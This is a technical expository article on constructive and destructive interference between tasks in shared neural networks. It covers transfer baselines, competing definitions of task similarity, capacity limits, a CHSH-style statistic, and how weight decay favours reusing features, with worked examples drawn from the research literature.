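# Constructive and Destructive Feature Interference Between Tasks in Shared Neural Networks

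## What tasks share in a neural network, and what counts as interference

Multi-task learning trains one neural network on several prediction tasks at once, with most of the network's weights shared by all of them. For example, a network that steers a car from camera images can also learn to find the edges of the road and to tell a one-lane road from a two-lane one. Learning these extra tasks sometimes improves the steering and sometimes worsens it. Researchers call the improvement positive transfer or constructive interference, and the worsening negative transfer or destructive interference.

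The idea goes back to Rich Caruana's work in the 1990s. In *Multitask Learning: A Knowledge-Based Source of Inductive Bias*, Caruana (1993) argued that collecting extra labels could be more practical than writing experts' knowledge into a learning program by hand. (An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well.) The steering example comes from *Multitask Learning*, in which Caruana (1997) trained a small network on images of a simulated road. Steering was the main output, and the network also had eight extra outputs, such as the position of the road's left edge. Its steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best of four sizes of single-task network. Caruana then shuffled the extra labels at random among the training examples, which kept the extra tasks but removed their link to the images. The gain vanished,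 so it must have come from the information in the labels.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives a theoretical bound on how many examples related tasks need when they share features. If n related tasks can all use one set of features, each task needs at most a + b/n examples, up to constants. Here a is the number a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures the size of the space of possible features. With a = 20 and b = 1,000, one task alone needs about 1,020 examples, while each of fifty tasks needs about 40, because they share the examples used to find the features. The bound assumes that the tasks are related, and Caruana complained in 1997 that nobody had adequately defined "related".

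### One backbone, several heads

Much of the theory uses the same simplified network. An input x is a list of d numbers. The shared backbone, a matrix of weights B, turns it into r activations, h = g(Bx), where g is a simple nonlinear function (or, in a linear network, does nothing). Each task t has its own head, a list of r weights aₜ, and its prediction is the weighted sum aₜ · h. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, calls this design hard parameter sharing. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, write the joint loss for k tasks as a weighted sum of the tasks' own losses:

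L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₖLₖ, where Lₜ = loss(aₜ · g(Bx), yₜ), summed over task t's examples.

The label yₜ is the correct answer, and the weight αₜ sets how much task t counts. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving every network weight a small step in the direction that reduces L fastest. A head appears in only one term of the sum, so only its own task moves it. B appears in every term, and its step is the weighted sum of the steps each task would make alone. In this model, then, tasks can affect each other only through B. Caruana's earlier *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* lists five mechanisms by which extra tasks help, and all five come from summing gradients at the shared layer.

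A feature is a property of the input that the backbone represents. In the usual idealisation, each feature has a direction, a vector u such that h · u is large when the property is present, and a head that needs the feature puts weight along u. This idealisation fits some features better than others. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), comparing numbers relies on their order, which lies along a single direction, while addition relies on Fourier modes, periodic functions of the numbers that take up several directions.

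The task signal is the part of the input that predicts a task's labels. In a linear task, where y = w · x plus noise, the signal is the target direction w. Two linear tasks have orthogonal signals when w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, and correlated signals when the angle is smaller.

### Transfer depends on the baseline

Wu and colleagues define transfer by training a model on the target task alone, training another on the target task and a source task together, and comparing the two on held-out data. The result can depend on which task in a pair is the target. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained vision networks on every subset of five tasks. Semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, did 8.50% better when it shared a network with surface-normal prediction, which estimates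 the way each surface faces. Surface-normal prediction did 11.29% worse in the same pair.

"Trained alone" also leaves open how big the lone network should be. Standley and colleagues compared their smaller joint networks with two sets of single-task networks, measuring size by the arithmetic operations a network needs per image:

| Tasks in the joint network | Each single-task network as large as the joint one | Single-task networks as large in total as the joint one |
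|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

A plus sign means that the joint network had the lower total loss. The same four-task network does clearly worse than the single-task networks in the middle column and modestly better in the right-hand column. The middle column gives the single-task side four times the computation, so it shows how much performance joint training loses when there is enough computation for four full-size networks. The right-hand column is the relevant comparison when total computation is fixed, but a better joint result there may only mean that a quarter-size network is too small for its task. Caruana tried single-task networks of many sizes and kept the best, which at least addresses the concern that the baseline was badly sized.

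*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares one network that diagnoses engine faults and predicts remaining engine life with two single-task networks that each use an identical encoder. The separate networks scored better on every metric, but the differences were not statistically significant. Together they needed 922,597 parameters, compared with 471,973 for the shared network. The paper justifies joint training by its use of fewer resources in deployment and does not claim better accuracy.

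Some writers, including Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues (2021) in *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share*, use "destructive interference" as another name for negative transfer. It is more useful to distinguish the two. Transfer is the net result at the end of training, while interference is a single effect of one task or feature on another. A task can suffer considerable interference and still benefit overall if another task's data improves a shared feature enough to outweigh it. Sharing can even help one part of a task and harm another. Caruana added a second output, trained on plain squared error, to a network that ranked pneumonia patients by risk. Errors in picking out the safest tenth of patients fell by 10.8%, while errors in picking out the safest half rose by 1.9%, though that rise was too small to be statistically significant.

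### Interference in the representation and in learning

Suppose the backbone has two activations and stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0.6, 0.8). Task 1's head reads along (1, 0). When feature 1 is absent and feature 2 has strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8), and the head outputs 0.6 where it should output 0. Feature 2 leaks into task 1's readout by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The leak is constructive if feature 2 is also evidence for task 1's label, and an error otherwise. This is interference in the representation, so it occurs even in a frozen network whenever feature 2 is present.

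A task's head can sometimes cancel interference from other features. With weights (1, −0.75), task 1's head still reads feature 1 at full strength and cancels feature 2 exactly, but the larger weights amplify any other noise. This works for two features in two dimensions. Once the backbone stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), no head can read one feature and cancel all the others.

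Interference in learning happens when an update for one task changes another task's loss. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two tasks' gradients on the shared weights and η the step size. A step for task 2 alone changes task 1's loss by about −η g₁ · g₂. With g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−0.5, 1) and η = 0.1, task 2's step raises task 1's loss by 0.05. Task 1's own step would lower it by 0.1, so task 1 still improves when both tasks train together, but half as fast.

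The damage can be worse than that. Caruana designed two tasks that could each be solved with either of two hidden representations, A or B for the first task and A or C for the second. When each task was equally likely to use either of its representations, joint training usually led both to use A. Caruana then changed the first task so that it always used B. The second task, which used A and C equally often when trained alone, now usually used C. The network had room for both solutions, but the first task's gradients had moved the shared layer away from A.

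The two kinds of interference can also occur together, when a training update causes errors in the readout. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), learning a second task harms the first even though both use the same features in the same way. Training on the second task strengthens those features, and the first task's old head then produces errors because it was calibrated to weaker ones.

### Five quantities called task similarity

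There are now at least five candidates for the definition of relatedness that Caruana lacked, and papers call all of them task similarity. One pair of small tasks, both about houses in a city, is enough to tell them apart. Each house has a floor area x₁ and a distance from the city centre x₂, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Larger houses tend to lie further out, so x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.8. Task 1 predicts heating cost, which depends only on floor area (y₁ = x₁). Task 2 predicts commuting time, which depends only on distance (y₂ = x₂).

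| Sense of similarity | What it compares | Value for the house tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Label correlation | y₁ and y₂ over the same houses | 0.8 |
| Angle between target directions | w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) | cosine 0 |
| Angle between readouts | the heads a₁ and a₂ | cosine 0 or 0.8, depending on the backbone |
| Overlap of input covariances | the directions along which each task's inputs vary | identical inputs |
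| Gradient cosine | the two gradients on B | anywhere from −0.98 to 0.98, depending on the heads |

**Label correlation.** *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) gives the correlation between the labels of two linear tasks as ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁ + σ₁²)(w₂ᵀΣw₂ + σ₂²)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and σ₁², σ₂² are the variances of the label noise. In the house example, adding noise of variance 1 to each label halves the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4, though the underlying rules stay the same. For any number of tasks, Khan uses total correlation, the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which is zero exactly when the labels are independent. For two Gaussian labels it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.51 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.4.

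Tasks with uncorrelated labels can still depend on the same inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, the labels x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated, but predicting either one requires both inputs. In *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025), multi-task training helped on a robot-arm dataset and a driving dataset, where the correlations between the two targets were about −0.009 and −0.006 respectively.

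The house tasks have orthogonal target directions, and their labels are correlated only because their inputs are. The cosine between the target directions w₁ and w₂ equals the label correlation when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the labels have no noise. Otherwise, the two can differ widely.

The similarity between two tasks' readout heads depends on the backbone as well as the tasks. Suppose one task predicts x₁ and the other predicts x₂. If the backbone passes x₁ and x₂ through unchanged, the heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If the backbone instead outputs x₁ + x₂ and 3(x₁ − x₂), the heads become (1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, −1/6), with cosine 0.8, although the tasks have not changed.

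Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, compare the main task's error with and without an auxiliary task. The main task has weight 1 and the auxiliary task weight β. Both read the same hidden features, and the labels are noisy. In the linear model, with the heads fixed at their correct values and a small learning rate, the main task's error is its single-task error times 1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β), where ρ is now the cosine between the heads. At ρ = 0 the auxiliary task has no effect. Otherwise, it lowers the error when β is below 1 and raises it when β is above 1. At ρ = 1, for example, it cuts the error by 17% if β = 0.41 and raises it by two thirds if β = 2, because the extra gradient averages out label noise but also acts like a larger learning rate.

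Wu and colleagues showed that transfer between tasks depends on their input covariances as well as their target directions. They paired a target task with each of two partner tasks. Both partners had the same target direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target task's direction. The first partner's inputs varied mostly along the same directions as the target task's inputs, while the second's varied mostly along others. With a backbone of width 1, the first partner helped the target task, but the second hurt it until the second had many more examples.

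Their score for the overlap equals √(tr(C₁C₂) / (tr C₁ · tr C₂)), where C₁ and C₂ are the two covariance matrices and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The house tasks score only 0.91 despite having identical inputs, because the score reaches 1 only if all the variation lies along one common direction. If task 2's houses came from another city, where large houses are near the centre and the correlation is −0.8, the score would drop to 0.42.

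**Gradient cosine.** For a linear backbone early in training, when predictions are still close to zero, the cosine between the tasks' gradients on B equals cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(Σ₁w₁, Σ₂w₂). For two tasks in the first city, the second factor is 0.98, even though the target directions are orthogonal. If task 2's data comes from the second city instead, that factor falls to 0. The first factor depends on how the heads are initialized. Two copies of the same task whose heads start with opposite signs have a gradient cosine of −1, so a measured conflict may depend more on when the gradients were measured than on the tasks.

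Khan's theorem concerns the second factor. If the inputs are first rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, the gradient cosine always has the same sign as the label correlation. Without the rescaling, the signs can differ. For example, with independent inputs of variances 4 and 1 and targets (1, 1) and (−1, 5), the target directions have cosine 0.55, the noise-free labels correlate at 0.08, and the gradients have cosine −0.42. These tasks could be called similar, unrelated or in conflict, depending on the measure used.

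The measures also give different results on real tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) covers the 66 pairs among twelve toxicity-prediction tasks. Gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.65 with the relationships found empirically between the tasks. The correlation was 0.03 for Task2Vec, which summarises a task by how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. The comparison favoured gradient similarity, because Task2Vec was designed for images and had not been adapted to molecules.

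Two tasks that train well together in one network may not do so in another. When Standley and colleagues repeated their pairwise experiments with a larger backbone, the gains and losses from joint training had a correlation of only 0.08 with those from the smaller one. The tasks and data were the same, so compatibility must depend partly on the network the tasks share.

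## Limited capacity and competition for dimensions

Tasks compete for dimensions only when the shared backbone has too few of them. Wu and colleagues make this precise for k regression tasks trained with squared error on a linear backbone with r activations. Let θₜ be the rule that task t would learn by itself. With plentiful data, θₜ is close to the task's target direction wₜ. By Proposition 1 of Wu and colleagues, if r is at least k, the joint loss has a minimum at which every task keeps exactly its own θₜ.

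The proof is by construction. The first activation computes θ₁ · x, the second computes θ₂ · x, and so on. Each head puts a weight of 1 on its own activation and 0 on the rest. Every task then has the lowest training loss it could have reached alone, so no other weights can lower the sum. The backbone needs only as many activations as there are linearly independent θₜ, which can be fewer than the number of tasks. For example, three tasks whose θₜ lie in one plane need only two activations. The construction also works with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, because a wide enough backbone can hold the single-task networks side by side.

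At this minimum the tasks neither hurt nor help each other, so a task with too few examples overfits exactly as it would alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that a designer has to limit the backbone's width to force any transfer.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the proposition. If every task has enough data to determine θₜ uniquely, every minimum of the joint loss is free of transfer, because all the tasks can reach their separate minima at once. But if a task has fewer examples than the input has dimensions, many rules fit its data equally well, and the outcome depends on which one training finds. Weight decay, for example, can favour shared directions even when the network is wider than the tasks need.

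Wu and colleagues also varied the width of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on six text-classification tasks. The joint network did best with 100 activations, while the best single-task networks had between 5 and 500 each, 1,205 in total. The joint network's average accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for the separate networks, but its accuracy on question classification was lower, at 78.7% compared with 85.7%. The largest gains were on two movie-review tasks whose sentences come from the same collection, so the joint network may have trained on some of its test sentences. The experiment is only a loose test of the proposition. Four of the tasks did best alone with more than 100 activations, so the best joint width probably reflects overfitting as well as capacity.

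### One dimension for two tasks

The smallest case in which tasks must compete has two tasks and one activation. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the label for task t is wₜ · x with no noise, where w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and cosine ρ. The backbone computes one number, b · x, where b also has length 1, and each head multiplies that number by its own weight. The best weight for task t is b · wₜ, which leaves a fraction 1 − (b · wₜ)² of the task's label variance unexplained.

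To minimise the total loss, training has to make (b · w₁)² + (b · w₂)² as large as possible. Its maximum is 1 + |ρ|, and b reaches it by pointing halfway between the two target directions. Each task therefore misses

(1 − |ρ|) / 2

of its signal variance. That is 5% at ρ = 0.9, 25% at ρ = 0.5 and 50% at ρ = 0. Trained alone in the same one-activation network, each task would miss nothing.

The formula contains |ρ| because a head can flip a sign. At ρ = −1, task 2's label is always the negative of task 1's. The backbone can use b = w₁ with head weights of 1 and −1, so sharing it harms neither task. For other negative values of ρ, b points halfway between w₁ and −w₂.

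At ρ = 0, the 50% figure is only an average, because (b · w₁)² + (b · w₂)² = 1 for every b in the plane of the two targets. An even split therefore has the same total loss as b = w₁, which fits task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, and the initial parameters determine which solution training reaches. If the loss weights α₁ and α₂ differ even slightly, the best backbone represents only the task with the larger weight. Correlated tasks are much less sensitive to differences in loss weight. At ρ = 0.9, doubling task 1's weight changes the losses from 5% each to about 2% for task 1 and 9% for task 2. Under squared error, measuring a task's labels in smaller units has the same effect as raising its weight, because its errors become numerically larger.

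Wu and colleagues give the general result for orthogonal tasks. For k equally weighted tasks and r activations, the smallest possible total loss is k − r, where each task's signal counts as 1. Ten such tasks sharing four activations lose at least six tasks' worth of signal. The network might represent four tasks perfectly and the other six not at all, or it might lose 60% of each task's signal.

The analysis above assumes uncorrelated inputs. If the shared inputs are correlated, the same formula holds with ρ as the correlation between the tasks' noise-free labels. The labels of the two house tasks correlate at 0.8, so a single activation equal to x₁ + x₂ captures all but 10% of the variance in each noise-free label.

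In this example, correlation between tasks can reduce the harm from sharing but can never make sharing beneficial. Because the labels are noise-free and the data are unlimited, training on one task adds no useful information about another.

### Capacity measured in information

Khan measures capacity in information instead of activations. The mutual information I(Z; X) between a representation Z and the input X is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, of the other. Khan constrains the shared representation to I(Z; X) ≤ C and derives a limit on the total information about the labels that the heads can draw from it.

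For each task, I(Z; Yₜ) = H(Yₜ) − H(Yₜ | Z), where H is entropy and the bar means "given". Now add this up over the k tasks. By the definition of total correlation (TC), the separate entropies H(Yₜ) sum to the joint entropy of all the labels plus TC. The entropies given Z likewise sum to the joint entropy given Z plus a leftover term, Δ, which is the total correlation that remains among the labels once Z is known. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

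I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Yₖ) = I(Z; all labels) + TC − Δ.

The backbone computes Z from X alone, so Z cannot hold more information about the labels than it holds about X. The first term on the right is therefore at most C. Δ is never negative, so

I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Yₖ) ≤ C + TC.

Coin flips make the terms concrete. Suppose there are two tasks, each label is a fair coin, and Z can hold one bit.

| Labels | What Z holds | I(Z; all labels) | TC | Δ | Total for the two heads |
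|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same coin twice | That coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two independent coins | The first coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two independent coins | Whether the coins match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

In the first row, both heads use the same bit. In the last row, Z holds a full bit about the pair of labels, but neither head can use it, because knowing whether two coins match gives no information about either one alone.

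Khan describes Δ as interference that the shared representation leaves unresolved, but the second row shows a weakness in that description. Task 1 uses the only bit and leaves none for task 2, which is the plainest form of competition, yet Δ is 0. Δ measures how dependent the labels remain once Z is known, which can differ from how badly any task performs.

For two Gaussian labels that correlate at 0.9, the earlier formula gives a total correlation of 0.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For any number of jointly Gaussian labels, the formula becomes −½ ln det R, where R is their correlation matrix. Three labels that all correlate at 0.9 therefore have a total correlation of 1.79 nats. With a budget C of 2 nats, two independent tasks can get at most 2 nats in total from the representation, while two tasks correlated at 0.9 can get at most 2.83. The extra 0.83 nats is not always available,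 because no single task can get more than C, which limits two tasks to 2C in total. With a budget of 0.1 nats, that limit is 0.2 nats however large the total correlation is.

Dividing the inequality by k shows that the average information per task is at most (C + TC)/k. For independent tasks, TC is zero and the limit falls as 1/k. Suppose a backbone with a 4-bit budget serves twelve independent yes-or-no labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each head gets at most a third of a bit on average, so at least two thirds of a bit of uncertainty remains per label on average. The average error rate then cannot be below about 17%. To keep an average of b bits per task, the budget must be at least kb − TC.

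Khan checked these relations in a simulated model with Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, where every term has an exact formula. At fixed capacity, average information per task fell as the number of weakly related tasks rose, and total information levelled off once the representation covered all the task directions. Because the terms come from formulas, the simulation confirms the algebra but is not evidence about trained networks.

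Khan's inequality does not by itself imply negative transfer, although Khan calls it unavoidable when new, unrelated tasks join a backbone of fixed capacity. With 4 bits, the first four yes-or-no tasks fit without loss. From the fifth on, some task must do worse than it would in its own 4-bit network. But twelve separate networks with a third of a bit each would do no better than the shared one, because a shared backbone could hold all their representations side by side. The same difference in baselines reversed the sign of some of Standley and colleagues' results. The inequality also assumes the best possible representation, so it does not account for limited data or failures of training.

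Width alone also doesn't limit how much information a layer can hold. A noise-free activation is a real number and could store two labels in alternating digits, so its capacity in nats is unlimited. The tasks in the one-activation example lose signal because a linear head cannot separate those digits. Khan makes the capacity finite by assuming that each activation carries noise of variance σ². Then r activations with total signal power κ hold at most (r/2) ln(1 + κ/(rσ²)) nats. With κ = 12σ², four activations hold at most 2.8 nats and eight hold at most 3.7. Doubling the width adds only about a third because the same signal power is spread over more activations.

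### Private features and clusters of tasks

One remedy for a crowded backbone is to give each task some private features, computed for its head alone. If task t's private features have a budget Cₜ, Khan's limit rises to C + C₁ + … + Cₖ + TC. Independent tasks still need as much total capacity as before, but no other task can use a task's private share, so private features prevent the arbitrary split that occurred at ρ = 0.

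Khan also argues that private features can only reduce Δ, because extra knowledge never raises entropy. The argument fails in general because Δ is a difference between entropies, which can grow even when both entropies fall. For example, with two independent coins and an empty representation, Δ is 0. Adding a feature that records whether the coins match raises Δ to 1 bit.

Another remedy is to divide the tasks into clusters, each with its own encoder, and to split the budget C among them. Clustering has a cost. If two correlated tasks end up in different clusters, two encoders have to store what one could have stored once. Khan measures this cost as TC between clusters, meaning the total correlation of all the labels minus the total correlations within the clusters. The theorem is that clustering gives the heads more information in total than one shared encoder if and only if

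Δ(shared) − sum of Δ(each cluster) > TC between clusters.

Suppose four tasks form two pairs, with labels that correlate at 0.9 within each pair and are independent across pairs. If the clusters match the pairs, clustering loses no information, and any reduction in Δ is a gain. If each cluster contains one task from each pair, the loss is 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 nats, and clustering helps only if it reduces Δ by more than that. In practice, Khan chooses the clusters by gradient cosine, which can substitute for label correlation under the conditions described earlier.

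The "if and only if" requires every encoder to use its whole budget for information about the labels. Khan assumes this in the proof but leaves it out of the theorem statement. Without this assumption, the comparison has another term, which can change the result in either direction.

The condition may also be impossible to meet with ideal encoders, because a single encoder with budget C can always hold the cluster encoders' outputs side by side, giving each head at least as much information as it had under clustering. Clustering can therefore match the total of the best possible shared encoder but cannot beat it. It wins only when training fails to find that encoder or the architecture cannot express it. This may be why clustering won in Khan's adapter experiments.

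### Where a small network runs out of room

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, tried to find the width at which a shared layer becomes too small. Their smallest experiment uses four binary inputs, x₁ to x₄. Task A₁ outputs x₁, and task A₂ outputs the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. Tasks B₁ and B₂ do the same with x₃ and x₄. The researchers trained a separate network, with one shared ReLU layer and two outputs, for each of the four pairs of an A task and a B task. They repeated this at every width from 1 to 20 with 100 random seeds, training and testing on all 16 possible inputs.

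They then scored every answer as +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. For the pair (Aᵢ, Bⱼ), the statistic Eᵢⱼ is the average product of the two scores. It is 1 when both outputs are always right. The four averages combine into

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

Physicists use this combination, the CHSH statistic, to test whether properties fixed in advance can explain measurements on pairs of particles. The same reasoning applies to tasks. If each task's score on a given input doesn't depend on which partner it trained with, the combination for that input is A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over inputs cannot exceed 2.

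| Hidden units | E₁₁ | E₁₂ | E₂₁ | E₂₂ | S | Runs with near-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 7–20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

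S peaks at 2.31 with three hidden units and then returns to 2.00. Wu, Zhao and colleagues call this return the Bell Boundary, after the physicist John Bell.

The number of units each pair needs is a plausible explanation. One ReLU unit can pass on a single binary input, and two are enough for an exclusive-or, which equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). By this count, the four pairs need 2, 3, 3 and 4 units. In *On Emergences of Non-Classical Statistical Characteristics in Classical Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group, Zhao, Wu and Hou (2026) give this kind of account, in which three units can fit every pair except the one with two exclusive-ors.

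Khan's inequality cannot capture this difference. A₁ and B₁ are independent one-bit labels, as are A₂ and B₂, so both pairs require the same amount of information. The second pair requires more computation, because the network has to build the features for A₂ and B₂ instead of copying them from the input.

The researchers found similar patterns in some larger models. One was a convolutional network for images of two handwritten digits. Its easy tasks were to detect one particular digit on the left or right, and its hard tasks were to name the digit there. S rose to 2.96 at an intermediate network size and fell back to 2.00 in larger networks. The researchers also adapted pretrained language models with LoRA, which adds trainable low-rank matrices to a model's frozen weights. The rank, from 1 to 64, served as the measure of capacity. With the older BERT model and a mixture of sentiment, paraphrase,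 commonsense and mathematics tasks, S peaked at 2.22, at rank 2. With the newer and much larger Qwen3-8B on mathematics, reading and logic tasks, S reached only 2.05. When BERT's four tasks were all paraphrase detection in different languages, S rose from 1.47 towards 2 but never exceeded it.

A value of S above 2 means that some task's results depended on its partner. A single network with all four heads could never exceed 2, because each head would have only one score per input. S can exceed 2 only because it combines four separately trained networks. According to Wu, Zhao and colleagues, the cause could be a backbone with too little capacity or a failure of the heads to converge independently of each other.

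The results at widths 4 and 5 suggest that limited capacity is not the only cause. S was still significantly above 2 at these widths, although 53% and 95% of the runs, respectively, reached near-zero loss. Four units are therefore enough for every pair, so the runs that failed at width 4 must have failed because of training. Extra width can also make training easier, so S returning to 2 in wider networks does not show whether the added capacity or the easier training was responsible.

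A more basic objection comes from psychology, where researchers have applied the same statistic to human answers. In *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data*, Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues (2015) point out that the limit of 2 applies only if each measurement has the same distribution whatever accompanies it. If the distribution changes, a value above 2 has no clear interpretation. The distributions did change in the small network. With three hidden units, A₂ was right 96% of the time beside B₁ and 88% beside B₂, and B₂ was right 95% of the time beside A₁ and 86% beside A₂.

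Dzhafarov and colleagues correct for such changes by subtracting, for each task, the difference between its average scores with its two partners. For the three-unit network, this lowers the statistic from 2.31 to about 1.95. The corrected value could not have exceeded 2, because A₁ and B₁ were always right at that width, which makes it equal to 2 minus four times the probability that A₂ and B₂ are both wrong on the same input. For the convolutional network, the correction lowers the peak of 2.96 to about 1.2. In both networks, the whole excess over 2 therefore comes from drops in accuracy that are visible without the statistic. The fall from 96% to 88% is the most direct evidence of competition in the study, since only the partner task changed.

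S adds even less in the language experiments. The two tasks in a pair use different datasets, and the researchers matched their examples at random, so whether one answer is right has no particular connection with whether the other is. Eᵢⱼ should therefore be close to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the two accuracies. The figures in the earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues fit this. For the hardest pair at rank 1, with accuracies of 79.9% and 68.9%, the formula gives 0.226, and the reported value is 0.222. The language experiments used only three seeds per setting, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of settings they tried.

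S can also miss a shortage of capacity. If all four pairs fit equally badly, each with E = c, then S = 2c, which is below 2. In the multilingual BERT model at rank 1, the four values of E were between 0.66 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.99 for the same tasks at rank 64, yet S was only 1.47. S exceeds 2 only when one pair fits much worse than the others, so it depends on how unevenly difficult the tasks are as well as on how much capacity they have.

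## Weight penalties and the reuse of features

A wide backbone can fit every task without any transfer, as Wu and colleagues proved, but it can often fit them equally well by sharing features. The training loss is the same either way, so something else must determine which solution the network learns. One candidate is weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. One feature that serves two tasks needs a smaller sum of squared weights than two features that serve one task each. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) works out how strong this preference for sharing is and which features it affects.

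### The cost of a shared feature

Take one ReLU unit in the backbone, with input weights w and head weights v₁ and v₂ for two tasks. Doubling w and halving both head weights leaves the outputs unchanged. What matters to task t is therefore the product βₜ = vₜ‖w‖, the strength with which it uses the unit. The squared weights do depend on the split. If w has length z, they add up to

z² + (β₁² + β₂²) / z².

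This is smallest when z² = √(β₁² + β₂²). The two terms are then equal, and the unit costs

2√(β₁² + β₂²).

Summed over all units, this penalty is called the group lasso. If two tasks use one feature at strength 1, the penalty is 2√2, or about 2.83. If each uses a feature of its own, the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. The gap widens with the number of tasks. With ten tasks, the penalty is about 6.3 for one shared feature and 20 for ten separate ones. The sign of the strengths doesn't matter, so a task that needs the feature with the opposite sign can share it with the same penalty.

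The step that balances input and output weights also applies to larger networks. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) state in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* that, wherever the loss plus weight decay is at its minimum, the input and output weight vectors of every ReLU unit have equal Euclidean norm, whatever the network's architecture.

In Caruana's experiment with a choice of hidden representations, joint training usually led both tasks to use the one they could share. The summed gradients favored this shared representation, and weight decay would too, because the penalty is smaller for one representation than for two.

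### Using a feature that another task has already paid for

Suppose the other task has so much data that its strength on a feature is effectively fixed at a. If the main task now uses the same feature at strength β, the cost rises by

2(√(a² + β²) − a).

When a = 0, the feature is new and the main task increases the penalty by 2|β|. When a is much larger than β, the increase is close to β²/a. For β = 1, the increase is 2 for a new feature, 0.83 for one that the other task uses at strength 1, and 0.10 for one that it uses at strength 10.

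The two limits also differ in whether the penalty favours sparse solutions. Suppose one rule uses a single feature at strength 1 and another uses four features at strength ½ each. If the features are new, the penalty is 2 for the first rule and 4 for the second, so it favours the rule with fewer features. If the other task already uses all of them at strength 10, the penalty is about 0.1 for both rules. In that case, the penalty favours reusing the other task's features but doesn't favour using only a few of them.

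Lippl and Lindsey tested these predictions on data from "teacher" models whose features they chose. Their linear teachers used up to 40 of 1,000 inputs. The linear networks they trained were diagonal, meaning each input has its own hidden unit and a feature is a single input. Their ReLU teachers had 15 inputs and six hidden units, and the networks they trained on data from these teachers had 1,000 hidden units. The auxiliary task had 1,024 examples, and they varied the number of main-task examples. They compared joint training with finetuning, in which they trained the network on the auxiliary task, gave it a new head, and then trained all its weights on the main task.

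When the two tasks used identical features, joint training and finetuning both generalised better than training on the main task alone. In the ReLU networks, training only a new head on the pretrained features did better still, since there was nothing left to learn in the backbone. When the tasks shared 20 or 30 of their 40 features, joint training and finetuning beat both single-task training and training only the head. Both methods could reuse the shared features and learn the rest. The ReLU results for partial overlap were similar. After joint training, the hidden units formed about as many clusters as there were distinct features across the two teachers.

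When the tasks shared no features, both methods still needed less data if the main task used fewer features, as the 2|β| limit predicts.

### The trade-off between sparsity and reuse

Most features fall between the two limits. Lippl and Lindsey describe these intermediate cases with two numbers, the order and the feature dependence. The order is the percentage by which the added penalty rises when β rises by 1%. At order 1 the penalty is proportional to β, which favours sparse solutions, and at order 2 it grows with β², which does not. The feature dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when a rises by 1%. It runs from 0, when the other task's use of the feature makes no difference, to −1, when doubling that use halves the penalty.

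They proved that the two numbers always add up to 1, and call this a conservation law. It holds because scaling a and β by the same factor scales the added penalty by that factor. Raising both by 1% therefore raises the penalty by 1%, and that rise is the sum of the two effects. A network can have a full preference for sparsity or full dependence on the other task's features, but not both, because any increase in one reduces the other by the same amount.

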